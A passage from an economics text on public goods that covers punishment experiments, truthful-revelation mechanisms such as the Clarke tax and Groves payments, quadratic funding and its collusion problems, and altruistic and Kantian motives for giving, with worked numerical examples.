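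Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner studied punishment in a 1992 laboratory experiment with a common resource that participants could overuse. When participants could fine each other but not talk, they overused the resource less, but the fines and the fees for imposing them cost more than the group gained. Groups that first talked and then chose their own penalties achieved most of the possible gains and seldom fined anyone. Fehr and Gächter point out that these groups stayed together for an unknown number of rounds and that members could build reputations, so punishing could have been in a selfish player's interest.

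### Punishment among strangers and partners

Fehr and Gächter designed their own experiment to remove that interest. Their 112 students played the linear game in groups of four for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and knew when each set would end. Some stayed in the same group, while others were randomly regrouped every round. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. Three points were enough to make free-riding unprofitable for a lone free rider with 44 tokens. They cost 4 tokens if one person assigned them all, but only 3 in total if three people assigned one each.

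| Groups | Average contribution, all rounds | Average contribution, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed every round, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Mixed every round, punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Fixed, punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In fixed groups with punishment, 82.5% of participants gave all 20 tokens in the last round, although selfish players would have given nothing. People who had given at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which took away about two thirds of their earnings. Contributions were much the same in sessions where nobody ever met the same person twice. In a further experiment, which the two economists published in 2002, cooperation among such strangers again flourished with punishment and broke down without it.

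In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. Fixed groups with punishment were earning more than those without by the fourth round, but mixed groups took nine rounds to catch up. In the last round, fixed groups earned about 20% more with punishment and mixed groups about 10% more. Players had to make the threat credible by carrying it out, and they did most of their punishing early on.

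*Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation* suggests that punishment may raise contributions even when the group doesn't see it, since fear of punishment can be as effective as punishment itself.

### When people punish contributors

Most of the early experiments used students in Western Europe and the United States. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment in 16 cities, with 1,120 students in total. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, m was 0.4, and each deduction point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

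In this game, each member earns 0.6 tokens more when every member contributes one more token, while each deduction point reduces the group's total earnings by 4 tokens. The last column of the table is the change in contributions multiplied by 0.6, before subtracting any cost of punishment.

| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change in earnings per member, before punishment costs |
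|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +5.5 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +5.2 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +3.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.0 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.4 |

In Melbourne the gain could pay for about 1.4 points per member per round. In Athens, any punishment at all was a net loss.

The difference lay mainly in whom people punished. In every city some participants punished others who had given at least as much as they had, and in several cities they punished them about as harshly as free riders. Students contributed less in cities where they punished contributors more (a rank correlation of −0.90). Revenge is a likely motive, because people who had been punished in one round punished contributors more in the next. Punishment of contributors was also harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms against tax evasion and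 fare dodging. This is a correlation across 16 student samples, so it can't show that strengthening the rule of law would reduce such punishment.

### Time and noise

In *The benefits of punishment* (2008), Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested whether the early losses are outweighed by later gains if the game lasts longer. Groups of three played for either 10 or 50 rounds, with an m of 0.5. Punishment moderately reduced earnings in the short game and greatly increased them in the long one, where the possibility of punishment was usually enough to sustain cooperation. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* notes that at the very end, people tried to get away with free-riding or punished with impunity.

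Even in a long game, punishment can fail to raise net earnings if players observe contributions inaccurately. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) found that when monitoring was perfect, harsher punishment raised both contributions and net earnings. When monitoring was imperfect, the usual kind of punishment significantly lowered net earnings, even in the long run. With very severe punishment, net earnings were about the same as with none. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite evolutionary models in which punishment is less likely to increase group earnings, even in the long run, when people have many ways to punish.

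### One experiment with 360 designs

These studies differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which differences matter. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size (2 to 20), length (1 to 30 rounds) and m (0.06 to 0.7). They recruited 7,100 people online and compared each design with and without punishment. They measured welfare on a scale from 0, where nobody contributes, to 1, where everybody contributes everything.

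| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, 320 exploratory conditions | 73% | 80% |
| Average contribution, 40 confirmatory conditions | 74% | 82% |
| Average welfare, exploratory | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Average welfare, confirmatory | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Best confirmatory design, welfare | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Worst confirmatory design, welfare | 0.72 | 0.40 |

Punishment raised contributions but, on average, lowered earnings after costs, though this loss was just short of statistical significance in the confirmatory conditions. Contributions were already high without punishment, so there was little to gain from raising them.

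The most useful predictor of whether punishment helped was whether players could talk to each other, as in Ostrom's experiment, which was about three times as important as any other feature. The second most useful was whether tokens started in the players' own accounts or in the common pool. Starting them in the pool made punishment work better when players could withdraw any amount, but worse when they had to withdraw all or nothing.

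In the experiments by Alsobay and colleagues, longer games made punishment more effective only when players could talk. This seems at odds with the Nottingham result, where groups gained from a long game without talking. The Nottingham groups had only three members and played for up to 50 rounds, longer than any game in those experiments. The cost and severity of a fine made almost no difference to the statistical model's predictions, although this may be a limitation of the model.

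That model explained 53% of the variation in outcomes across the 20 new punishment designs. Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to predict the outcomes. On average, both groups did barely better than someone who guessed the same figure every time, and none of the 553 beat the model. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, cautions that these games differ greatly from settings such as vaccination or recycling, and advises policymakers to run such an experiment in their own setting.

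## Provision when members' valuations are private

A group often doesn't know what a good is worth to each of its members, and members may gain by misstating it. Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 40, 30, 30 and 10 to four members. Its total value is 110, so the group should build it. If members pay in proportion to the values they report, as under Lindahl shares, the first member pays 36.4 when everyone is honest. If she reports 31, the group still builds the project and she pays only 30.7. A Pigouvian subsidy has the same problem, since its rate also depends on members' valuations.

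Charging each member a fixed 25 removes the reason to understate but creates a reason to exaggerate. The first three members would report whatever figure got the project built, and the fourth, who loses 15, would claim that it harms him greatly. A majority vote happens to work here, but it would reject a project worth 90, 20, 20 and 20 to the four members.

### The Clarke tax

Edward Clarke proposed a remedy in 1971. The members still split the cost of 100 equally, and each reports a value. A member's net value is the reported value minus the share of 25. The net values add up to 10, so the group builds the project. Any member whose report changes the decision then pays a tax equal to the other three members' combined loss from the change.

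| Member | Value | Net value | Others' net total | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 15 | −5 | 5 |
| Second | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Third | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fourth | 10 | −15 | 25 | 0 |

Only the first member changes the outcome. The other three would together lose 5 from the project and would not build it without her, so she pays 5.

Her report affects whether the group builds the project, but not the tax she pays if it does. If she reports more than 30, the project is built and she pays a tax of 5. If she reports less than 30, it is not built and she pays nothing. The project's net value to her is 15, so she wants it at that tax, and a truthful report gets it built. If it were worth only 28 to her, she would not want it at that tax, and a truthful report would stop it. The fourth member could stop the project by claiming a net loss of more than 25, but he would then pay a tax of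 25 to avoid a loss of 15. The same reasoning applies to every member whatever the others report, so telling the truth is a dominant strategy.

The group cannot return the 5 to its members without giving some of them a reason to misreport. If it divided the tax equally, each member would get 1.25, and the second member could gain by reporting 26 instead of 30. The group would still build, but the net total for everyone except the first member would fall to −9, which would raise her tax to 9 and his refund to 2.25. Returning the 5 to the first member would cancel the tax, and the fourth member could then block the project without paying. The 5 therefore has to leave the group, which halves the group's gain of 10.

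### Groves payments and the external effect

Clarke's tax belongs to a family of payments that Theodore Groves described in 1973. The group chooses the outcome with the highest total of reported net values, and each member receives

payment = (the others' total reported net value from that outcome) + h

where h is any amount that does not depend on the member's own report. Adding the member's own net value gives the total for the whole group plus h. Each member therefore wants the group to choose the outcome with the highest total, and an honest report leads it to do so. Clarke's version sets h to minus the highest total that the others could have reached without the member.

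When a good can be provided in any amount, a member's tax changes with the amount at the rate of the marginal external effect on the others. In the example with diminishing returns, a unit costs 4, the four members pay 1 each for it, and the next unit is worth 10 − G to each. Suppose it is worth 14 − G to one of them instead. The other three would choose 9 units, and beyond that their combined marginal loss is 3(G − 9). If the one member is charged at that rate, she wants more until 13 − G = 3(G − 9), which gives the efficient total of 10. Her tax is 1.5, the others' combined loss from the tenth unit. If all four valued the good alike, no member would change the decision, so nobody would pay a tax.

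Members can avoid the tax by agreeing on their reports. If the second member reports 35 instead of 30, the first no longer changes the outcome, so she saves 5 and he loses nothing. Two members who both report a value of 1,000 can get any project of this size built, however little it is worth, and neither pays a tax. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) call the system vulnerable to collusion and risky for participants in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. They note that variants have succeeded in laboratory experiments, though other researchers consider such mechanisms generally impractical.

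### Truthful, efficient and balanced

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1977 that if members may have any valuation, only Groves payments make truth-telling a dominant strategy and the decision efficient. These payments cannot always add up to zero, as a case with two members shows. Suppose each has a net value of 10 or −15, so the group builds only if both report 10. Each member receives the other's reported net value if the group builds, plus an amount h that depends only on the other's report. For the payments to add up to zero, the two h's must add up to −20 when both report 10, and to 0 in the other three cases. The two cases with matching reports use every h once, and so do the two cases with different reports, so the h's must have the same total over each pair of cases. But the first total is −20 and the second is 0, so no choice of h balances the payments in all four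 cases.

Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025) state in *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* that if users cannot be excluded, no mechanism can be fully efficient, truthful and exactly budget-balanced at once.

Groves and John Ledyard gave up dominant strategies in 1977. In their scheme, each member names an amount to add to the good, which may be negative, and the total of these amounts is G. Members split the cost equally, and each also pays a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between their own amount and the others' average. A refund that depends only on how much the others' amounts vary returns exactly the money that the penalties bring in. In a Nash equilibrium, each member's value for one more unit equals

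c/n + γ × (own amount − average amount)

where c is the unit cost and γ sets the size of the penalty. The gaps from the average add up to zero, so the members' values add up to c, which is Samuelson's condition.

In the example with one keener member and γ = 1, she names 5.5 and the others name 1.5 each, which adds up to the efficient total of 10. She pays 16 and the others pay 8 each, which covers the cost of 40. But members can find their best amounts only if they know or can learn what the others will name. Buterin and colleagues object that this is a strong assumption, and point out that some people may end up worse off than if they had stayed out.

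Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet made a different concession in 1979. Their scheme guarantees only that truth-telling is the best response if the others also tell the truth. Members need to know only the probabilities of the others' possible valuations, and each member pays the expected effect of their report on the others.

Suppose two neighbours equally split the cost of a project, which is 100. The project is worth 80 or 60 to the first and 50 or 30 to the second, with each value equally likely. They should build unless the values are 60 and 30. If the first neighbour's value is 60, she gains 10 whenever they build, so she would like to report 80. Reporting 80 changes the decision only when the second values the project at 30, which happens half the time. He then loses 20, so his expected loss is 10, and she has to pay him 10 whenever she reports 80, whatever he reports.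 If her value is 60, reporting 80 now costs her 10 and brings an expected gain of 5. If her value is 80, reporting it honestly brings an expected gain of 15, which is more than the 10 she pays. The decision is efficient, and the payment stays between the neighbours. But if the second neighbour values the project at 30, he expects to lose 5 and would refuse to take part if he could.

A group that can exclude people may instead give up some efficiency. Hervé Moulin and Scott Shenker studied schemes in which the group offers everyone an equal share of the cost, drops those who refuse and divides the cost again among the rest. In the opening example, the fourth member refuses to pay 25, the second and third refuse 33.3, and the first refuses 100, so the group forgoes its gain of 10. According to Onyeze and colleagues, the loss under such schemes can be as large as the cost times (½ + ⅓ + … +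 1/n), which is about 108 here, and no truthful scheme that meets some mild conditions can guarantee a smaller loss.

### Large groups that anyone may leave

The right to refuse matters much more in a large group. Suppose a good costs 20 per member and is worth either 10 or 40 to each, with equal probability. Members who report 10 will pay at most 10. Those who value the good at 40 can also report 10, so they will pay more only to the extent that an honest report makes provision more likely. In a large group, a single report hardly changes that likelihood. The average payment therefore cannot rise much above 10, well below the cost of 20.

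With a hundred members, the good is worth its cost more than 99.9% of the time, but a scheme that covers its costs on average can provide it at most about 12% of the time. With ten thousand members, that limit falls to about 1.2%. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved more generally in 1990 that if the cost per member stays fixed and is more than the good is worth to those who value it least, the chance of provision falls towards zero as the group grows.

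Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, reaches a similar conclusion for a firm that doesn't know how likely each valuation is and plans for the worst cases. In large groups, the firm is likely to provide the good only when nearly everybody values it highly.

### Quadratic funding

An outside sponsor can get around the limit by paying part of the cost. Under quadratic funding, which Buterin and colleagues proposed, people give what they like to a project, and the sponsor tops up the gifts so that the project receives

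F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the gifts. Write S for the sum of the square roots, so that F = S². One more unit from a member who gives c raises F by S/√c, which is more than 1 whenever somebody else also gives. The member gives until the extra funding is worth exactly what it costs, so the value of one more unit of funding to that member is

V′ = √c / S

The square roots add up to S, so the right-hand sides add up to 1. In equilibrium, the members together therefore value one more unit of funding at 1, which is Samuelson's condition. The sponsor does not need to know anybody's valuation, or even who the beneficiaries are. Buterin and colleagues count this as an advantage over Groves and Ledyard's scheme, but their proof assumes complete information, and a member's best gift still depends on what the others give.

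In the example with diminishing returns, each of the four identical members gives 2.25 in money. The project receives (4 × 1.5)² = 36, which buys the efficient 9 units. The members together pay 9 of the 36, so each pays a sixteenth of the cost, compared with a quarter under Lindahl shares. In general, when n identical members each give c, the project receives n²c and their gifts cover only 1/n of the cost.

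### Who pays the rest

If the members pay the missing 27 through an equal tax and take that tax into account when they give, they fund 8.25 units instead of 9. Buterin and colleagues show that in a large society such members would stop giving when another unit of funding is still worth about 2 to them together, instead of 1. This underfunding doesn't occur if a philanthropist whose wealth they don't care about covers the gap.

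Philanthropists have limited funds, however. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, points out that the match grows with the number of pairs of givers, and so roughly with the square of the number of givers. He studied two 2020 rounds, lasting 19 and 16 days, on Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software. In the main categories, the match due under the formula exceeded the available pool in less than four days. Gitcoin then scaled every match down to fit, typically to between a tenth and a twentieth of the full amount.

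Scaling down the match weakens the incentive to give. If the sponsor pays half of the full match, the four members provide 8.4 units and the match costs about 20 instead of 27. Scaling down also favours projects with few givers. At a tenth of the full match, another dollar would be worth about $3.60 to the supporters of a project with five equal givers, but about $9.20 to those of a project with a hundred. Buterin and colleagues' argument that the limited pool would go approximately where it does most good holds only if every project has many givers.

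Tor Project's *Funding internet freedom together* describes a 2026 funding round run by the nonprofit behind the Tor privacy browser. The round raised more than $200,000. About $27,000 of that came from 580 donors, who made 662 gifts averaging $41, and sponsors supplied most of the rest. The Defiant's *Tor Project and Funding the Commons Launch Web3-Native Crowdfunding Campaign* names four sponsors that put up an initial $115,000. TechRadar's headline, *Tor Project proved a crowd of small givers can bankroll internet freedom*, therefore overstates what the small givers paid for, though their gifts did influence how the sponsors' money was divided. According to Tor Project figures, at one point in the campaign a browser with $1,962 from 63 donors was due a match of $83,325, while a help desk with $2,502 from 13 donors was due $13,076.

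### Fraud, collusion and friendship

A rule that rewards the number of givers also rewards pretending to be several people. In an example from Buterin and colleagues, a sponsor pays a tenth of the full match, and one person poses as 20 donors who each give $1 to a project they control. Under the formula, the fraudster gets back $58, which is $40 plus nine tenths of the $20 given, and even two identities make a profit. Buterin and colleagues count only the $40, so they conclude that the fraud is profitable only with more than ten identities. Gitcoin's *Sybil Analysis* describes how fake donors take matching funds from legitimate projects, and recommends checking for them.

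Groups of real people can do the same, but each member has an incentive to free-ride. Suppose 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project and share the match of about $1 million equally, so each receives $10,000. A member who gives nothing still receives $9,801 and keeps the $1,000, ending up $801 better off.

Rounds recur, however, and Pasquini shows that project teams can use trigger strategies to sustain a deal to fund one another's projects. With 25 participants and a twentieth of the full match, the deal is still profitable if about 60% of them keep to it. He found that teams had returned at least 20% of the gifts their projects received from members of other teams. This does not prove collusion, because teams may also like each other's work.

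Friendship alone can distort the result. If each of the four identical members values a gain to another member at a third of a gain to themselves, they give more and the project receives enough for 9.5 units, which is past the optimum. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that quadratic funding generally overshoots when givers care about one another. When the pool is limited, the extra money for well-connected projects leaves less for the others. Six of the eight volunteer organisers interviewed for the paper said that Gitcoin's rounds favoured the most popular projects.

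Miller and colleagues designed a modified rule that gives more weight to support from different social groups. In simulations with 25 givers in five groups, it did at least as well as the original at every level of concern for others that they tried. Of the 38 rounds that Gitcoin hosted after introducing the rule in late 2023, 32 used it or a blend of it and the original. All eight organisers thought it distributed money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part, because an extra donor no longer always increases a project's match.

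## Altruism, warm glow and Kantian reasoning

Under quadratic funding, friends contribute more than the social optimum because the formula already corrects for the benefits to others that selfish givers ignore. When there is no such correction, concern for other people can close some or all of the shortfall from the optimum without a sponsor, a contract or a threat of punishment.

### A weight on the others' payoffs

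Suppose each member values a gain to any other member at k times an equal gain to themselves. Economists call such a person an altruist, and k is the degree of altruism. An altruist counts k times the marginal external effect, which is u2 when everybody gives the same amount, so an interior symmetric equilibrium needs

u1(x; x) + k × u2(x; x) = 0

This is the condition for a selfish best response when k = 0 and for the social optimum when k = 1. In the running example it becomes 2 − x + 6k = 0, so each member gives 2 + 6k.

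| k | Running example: each gives | Payoff each | Diminishing returns: total (optimum 9) | Linear game: each gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| ¼ | 3.5 | 21.9 | 7.7 | 0 |
| ½ | 5 | 27.5 | 8.4 | any amount |
| ¾ | 6.5 | 30.9 | 8.8 | 20 |
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 9 | 20 |

The payoffs leave out any satisfaction that members take in one another's gains. If each member gives the others' payoffs half the weight of their own, contributions rise halfway from the free-riding level to the social optimum. This recovers three quarters of the payoff lost to free-riding, because the loss grows with the square of the shortfall in contributions.

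In the linear game, u1 is −0.6 and u2 is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so altruism has no effect until k reaches 0.5, and above that everyone contributes everything. In general, the threshold for k is (1 − m)/((n − 1)m), which is also the critical discount factor in the repeated game. The two are equal because a patient player who keeps contributing gives up 1 − m in each round and receives (n − 1)m from the others one round later.

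Sugden (1984), in *Reciprocity*, doubted that altruism could explain voluntary giving. If people care about one another's welfare, he argued, that welfare becomes another public good, and "we are back to square one". The example with diminishing returns partly supports him. Altruism with k = ⅓ raises the group's provision from 6 units to 8. But once the others have given 8, the fourth member gives nothing, and if the government buys 3 units, private gifts still fall by 3.

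### Warm glow and guilt

Altruists care about the total amount of the public good, whoever pays for it. People may also enjoy the act of giving, which Andreoni called a warm glow. *Giving with Impure Altruism* (Andreoni, 1989) models people who have both motives, and *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) lists social pressure, guilt and sympathy as further reasons to give.

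Suppose that in the running example each unit gives its contributor a glow worth 6. The best response rises from 2 to 8, which was the efficient contribution without the glow. Because the glow is a private benefit, it raises u1 but leaves u2 at 6. If the glow counts as part of welfare, the optimum also rises by 6, to 14. Including the glow, each member would earn 98 at the optimum, compared with 80 when all give 8. The gap in contributions is still 6 and the loss is still 18.

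Altruism doesn't change the optimum in this way. If the total also includes the satisfaction members take in each other's payoffs, each payoff has weight 1 + 3k, so the same contributions maximise the total.

Guilt can produce a better outcome than warm glow. Suppose members feel guilt equivalent to a loss of 6 for every unit they give below 8, and feel nothing extra for giving more than 8. Each then gives 8, and since nobody feels guilty, each earns 32. The group cannot do better, because a ninth unit relieves no guilt and costs its giver more than it is worth to all four members. This requires members to feel guilty about giving less than the right amount, so they need to know what that amount is.

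Warm glow also makes crowding out partial. In the example with diminishing returns, suppose a gift of x brings its giver a glow of 4x − x²/2. Each selfish member then gives 2, for a total of 8. If the government buys 3 units, each member's gift falls only to 1.4, because the next unit given brings more glow when the gift is smaller. The total rises to 8.6. Andreoni also concluded that moving income from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones raises the total.

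### Asking what would happen if others did the same

People who care nothing for others' payoffs may still give more if they judge an action by what would happen if others took it too. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, described such a person in two-person interactions, and Alger and Weibull (2016), in *Evolution and Kantian morality*, extended the idea to groups. A homo moralis with a degree of morality k chooses the contribution that would give her the highest average payoff if each other member independently switched to it with probability k. She is selfish if k = 0. If k = 1, she picks the x that maximises V(x), and they call her homo kantiensis, after Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could will everybody to follow.

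This leads to the same condition as altruism. A homo moralis who considers giving one more unit imagines that k(n − 1) others on average do so as well, and each of their units is worth q to her. An altruist counts k times the gain of q that her unit brings each of the n − 1 others. Both add k(n − 1)q, which is k × u2. In the running example, an altruist and a homo moralis with the same k both give 2 + 6k whatever the others do, so we cannot identify their motives from their contributions alone.

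The economist John Roemer proposed a related rule, Kantian equilibrium, in 2010. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) defines it as a set of contributions at which no player would prefer everybody to scale theirs by the same factor. If the four members give x each and all scale by a, each earns 8ax − a²x²/2. When x = 8, this is highest at a = 1, so the optimum is an equilibrium. Giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because any multiple of zero is zero.

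*The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) points out that each person in Roemer's equilibrium still maximises her own payoff. The paper contrasts this with a Berge equilibrium, in which the others' choices are together the best possible for each player. This amounts to putting all the weight on other people's payoffs. In the running example with a limit of 20 units per member, everybody would give 20, and each would end up with 160 − 200 = −40.

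### Where altruists and Kantians part

The equivalence between altruism and Kantian reasoning holds only at a smooth symmetric point. Suppose the group building the weakest-link flood wall is in its worst equilibrium, where everyone contributes 0. A full altruist (k = 1) also contributes 0, because raising one stretch alone costs 4 a unit and helps nobody. A homo kantiensis chooses the level that would be best if everyone chose it, so she contributes 6. If the others stay at 0, she pays 24 and nobody benefits.

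A partial moralist contributes only if she gives enough weight to the chance that all three others would copy her. The first unit of a wall is worth 10 to her and costs her 4, so 10k³ must exceed 4, where k is the weight she gives to each of the others copying her. This requires k to be above about 0.74. The threshold is 0.4 in a pair and about 0.94 in a group of 15.

Altruism also allows equilibria in which everyone builds too high. If everyone has built to 9, a full altruist won't cut back, because the four members together would lose at least as much from a lower stretch as she would save. Yet each member earns 13.5 at 9, compared with 18 at 6.

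Kantian reasoning does badly when one person's effort is enough. Under the best-shot rule, four Kantians who each choose a fixed height all build to 6 and earn 72 in total, while four selfish members earn 144 when only one of them builds. Four full altruists can reach the optimum, a single wall of 9. If the Kantians each toss a coin to decide whether to build to 8, their total averages 116, still below the selfish members' 144.

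Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, found that altruism and Kantian morality can each improve or worsen the outcome. In repeated play, people who give generously even after cooperation breaks down lose less from the breakdown, but they also gain less by defecting. In the running example, the discount factor needed to sustain 8 units each stays at 0.5 for moralists and falls to 1/(2 + 3k) for altruists, so neither motive makes cooperation harder to sustain. In some other games, the smaller loss from a breakdown outweighs the smaller gain from defecting, and selfish players find it easier to keep cooperating.

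### Does one person's choice move the others?

In a game played once, where everyone chooses at the same time, no member's choice affects another's. In the group of four, a member who gives 8 because it would be good if everyone did earns −4 when the others give 2. Choosing as though the others would follow looks like what critics call "magical reasoning".

Alger and Weibull reply that homo moralis has no false beliefs about other people. She predicts their actions correctly and still judges her own partly by what would happen if they copied it. On this account k describes what she values, much as a warm glow does.

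The others' choices can also be related to hers without her causing them, as when two people with the same training reason their way to the same answer. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define a similarity equilibrium for such cases. Each player assumes that if she switches strategy, each of the others will make the same switch with probability b. In equilibrium, no player expects to gain by switching. With b = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and with b = 1 everyone plays the strategy that is best if all share it. In their public goods game, three players divide 1.5 times what they contribute, so m is 0.5 and the formula above gives (1 − 0.5)/(2 × 0.5) = 0.5. This matches their finding that full cooperation is the only equilibrium when b exceeds 0.5.

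They present the formalism as new, but when b is the same for every pair, their condition is the same as for a group whose members are all homo moralis of degree b. The interpretation differs because b is a probability and k is a moral weight. Philosophers disagree about whether such a probability is a reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theory treats one's own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice causes, so its followers keep their tokens however high b is. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept as a description of behaviour and don't try to settle the dispute. They told nine language models how similar a partner's decision-making was to the model's own. Higher stated similarity usually led to more cooperation, though the models differed greatly.

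For values of b between 0 and 1, some games have no similarity equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues' example is equivalent to rock-paper-scissors in which each player gets 1 for a tie, 2 for a win and −2 for a loss. If both play rock, each gets 1, but a player who switches to paper gets 2 if the other stays and 1 if the other copies. If both choose at random, each gets ⅓ on average, but a player who switches to a fixed choice gets ⅓ on average if the other stays and 1 if the other copies. In both cases, switching raises the player's expected payoff.

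Sugden objected on moral grounds to Kantian giving, which he called "unconditional commitment", because it obliges you to help people who refuse to help you. He doubted that ordinary people would accept this. Kantian giving also implies that people contribute to every public good they benefit from, whereas voluntary funding often fails. He proposed a weaker principle of reciprocity, under which you must give a certain amount if everybody else in the group gives at least that much, unless it is more than you would want everybody to give.

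Under this principle, every common contribution from 2 to 8 is an equilibrium in the running example. Members who expect 2 from one another will give 2, though all of them would give 8 if they knew the others would. If one person rejects the principle, the others can still cooperate, because the obligation also holds within smaller groups. If the fourth member insists on giving 2, the other three can give 6 each, which maximizes their combined payoff. They then earn 22 each and the free rider earns 38.

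### Unequal incomes

In a symmetric game, "doing the same" has an obvious meaning. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality*, show what happens when two people have different incomes. They assume that people keep to a Kantian rule once they have adopted it. Their preferences rank outcomes by private consumption times total gifts, as in the earlier income examples. Take incomes of 9 and 15:

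| Rule | Poorer person gives | Richer person gives | Poorer person's payoff | Richer person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1 | 7 | 64 | 64 |
| Kantian, scaling gifts | 4.5 | 7.5 | 54 | 90 |
| Kantian, scaling consumption, equal shares | 3 | 9 | 72 | 72 |
| Kantian, scaling gifts, after a transfer of 2 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 66 | 78 |

If people consider scaling everyone's gifts by the same factor, each gives half their income. The poorer person then does worse than in the Nash equilibrium and has no reason to join. Sloev and Lianos prove that this happens whenever the richer income is more than 5/4 of the poorer one. A transfer before the game can solve this. If the richer person transfers 2 to the poorer one, both prefer the Kantian outcome to their Nash payoff of 64.

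People could instead ask what would happen if everybody scaled their private consumption. The poorer person prefers that rule and the richer person prefers scaling gifts, so they disagree about what counts as acting alike. Scaling consumption also does not determine who consumes how much, since any division of 12 units between the two satisfies the rule and is efficient. With equal incomes, the first two problems disappear and an equal split is the natural answer to the third. Sugden met the same difficulty in 1984 and left open whether equal effort means equal hours, equal sums of money or equal shares of income.

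### Whether such preferences survive

A person who gives more than a selfish best response earns less than a selfish member of the same group. If children inherit or copy the preferences of people who do well, generosity might die out. Alger and Weibull proved that the outcome depends on assortativity, σ, the probability that any other member of a rare type's group is also of that type. If groups form at random in a very large population, σ is zero. It is higher if people mostly deal with, and learn their values from, those who live nearby or share their culture.

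Suppose everybody in a population gives 2 in the running example and earns 14. With σ = ¼, a rare newcomer who gives x faces others who give ¼x + ¾ × 2 on average, and so earns

2x + 6(¼x + 1.5) − x²/2

The newcomer earns the most, 15.1, by giving x = 3.5, so the more generous type spreads. Once everybody gives 3.5, each earns 21.9 and no newcomer can do better. A newcomer who gave the efficient 8 would earn only about 11.8.

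For general σ, the stable contribution in the running example is 2 + 6σ, which is what a homo moralis with k = σ gives. Alger and Weibull's theorem shows that, in a wide range of symmetric games, a degree of morality equal to σ is stable and any preferences leading to different equilibrium behaviour are not. Selfishness is stable only if σ is zero. In the running example, an altruist with k = σ gives the same amount as the homo moralis and would survive equally well.

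The theorem assumes that nobody can see anyone else's preferences. In a stable population, people give an amount that no rare newcomer can do better by changing, which is less than the optimum of 8 unless σ is 1. In the linear game, nobody would pool a token unless σ exceeded 0.5. Biologists call σ relatedness, and its value for full siblings is 0.5.

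## What people contribute in experiments

Most people contribute some of their tokens but not all, whereas in theory selfish players of the linear game would contribute nothing and sufficiently altruistic ones would contribute everything. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West combined data on 237 versions of the game from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants who could not talk to, punish or reward one another. On average, people contributed 49% of their tokens in the first round and 2.4 percentage points less in each later round. At that rate, the average contribution falls to about 27% by round ten.

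Individual groups can be far from this average. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), a study of experiments in 134 Honduran villages, reports that some groups settle into lasting high cooperation and others into lasting low cooperation.

### Group size and the return from the pool

Olson's dilution argument predicts that larger groups give less. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, varied group size and the return m separately, using groups of four and ten and returns of 0.3 and 0.75. Larger groups did not contribute less with m held constant, but they did when m fell as the group grew, as it does when members divide a fixed benefit.

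Isaac et al. later ran experiments with groups of up to 100 people in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*. According to *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the optimum than groups of 4 and 10 when m was 0.3, but size made no significant difference when m was 0.75. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013) also found, in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, that groups of eight gave more than groups of four when m was low.

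Altruism would produce this pattern. An altruist who puts weight k on the others' payoffs pools everything if k is above (1 − m)/((n − 1)m). At m = 0.3, this threshold falls from 0.78 in a group of four to 0.06 in a group of 40, so the larger group should have many more people above it. At m = 0.75, the threshold is already down to 0.11 in a group of four, so increasing the group size should have little effect.

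Ledyard's survey *Public Goods*, which covered research up to 1995, listed communication and the return from the pool among the strong influences on giving. It also warned that the many influences interact in unknown ways and that "nothing is known for sure".

### Giving as much as the others give

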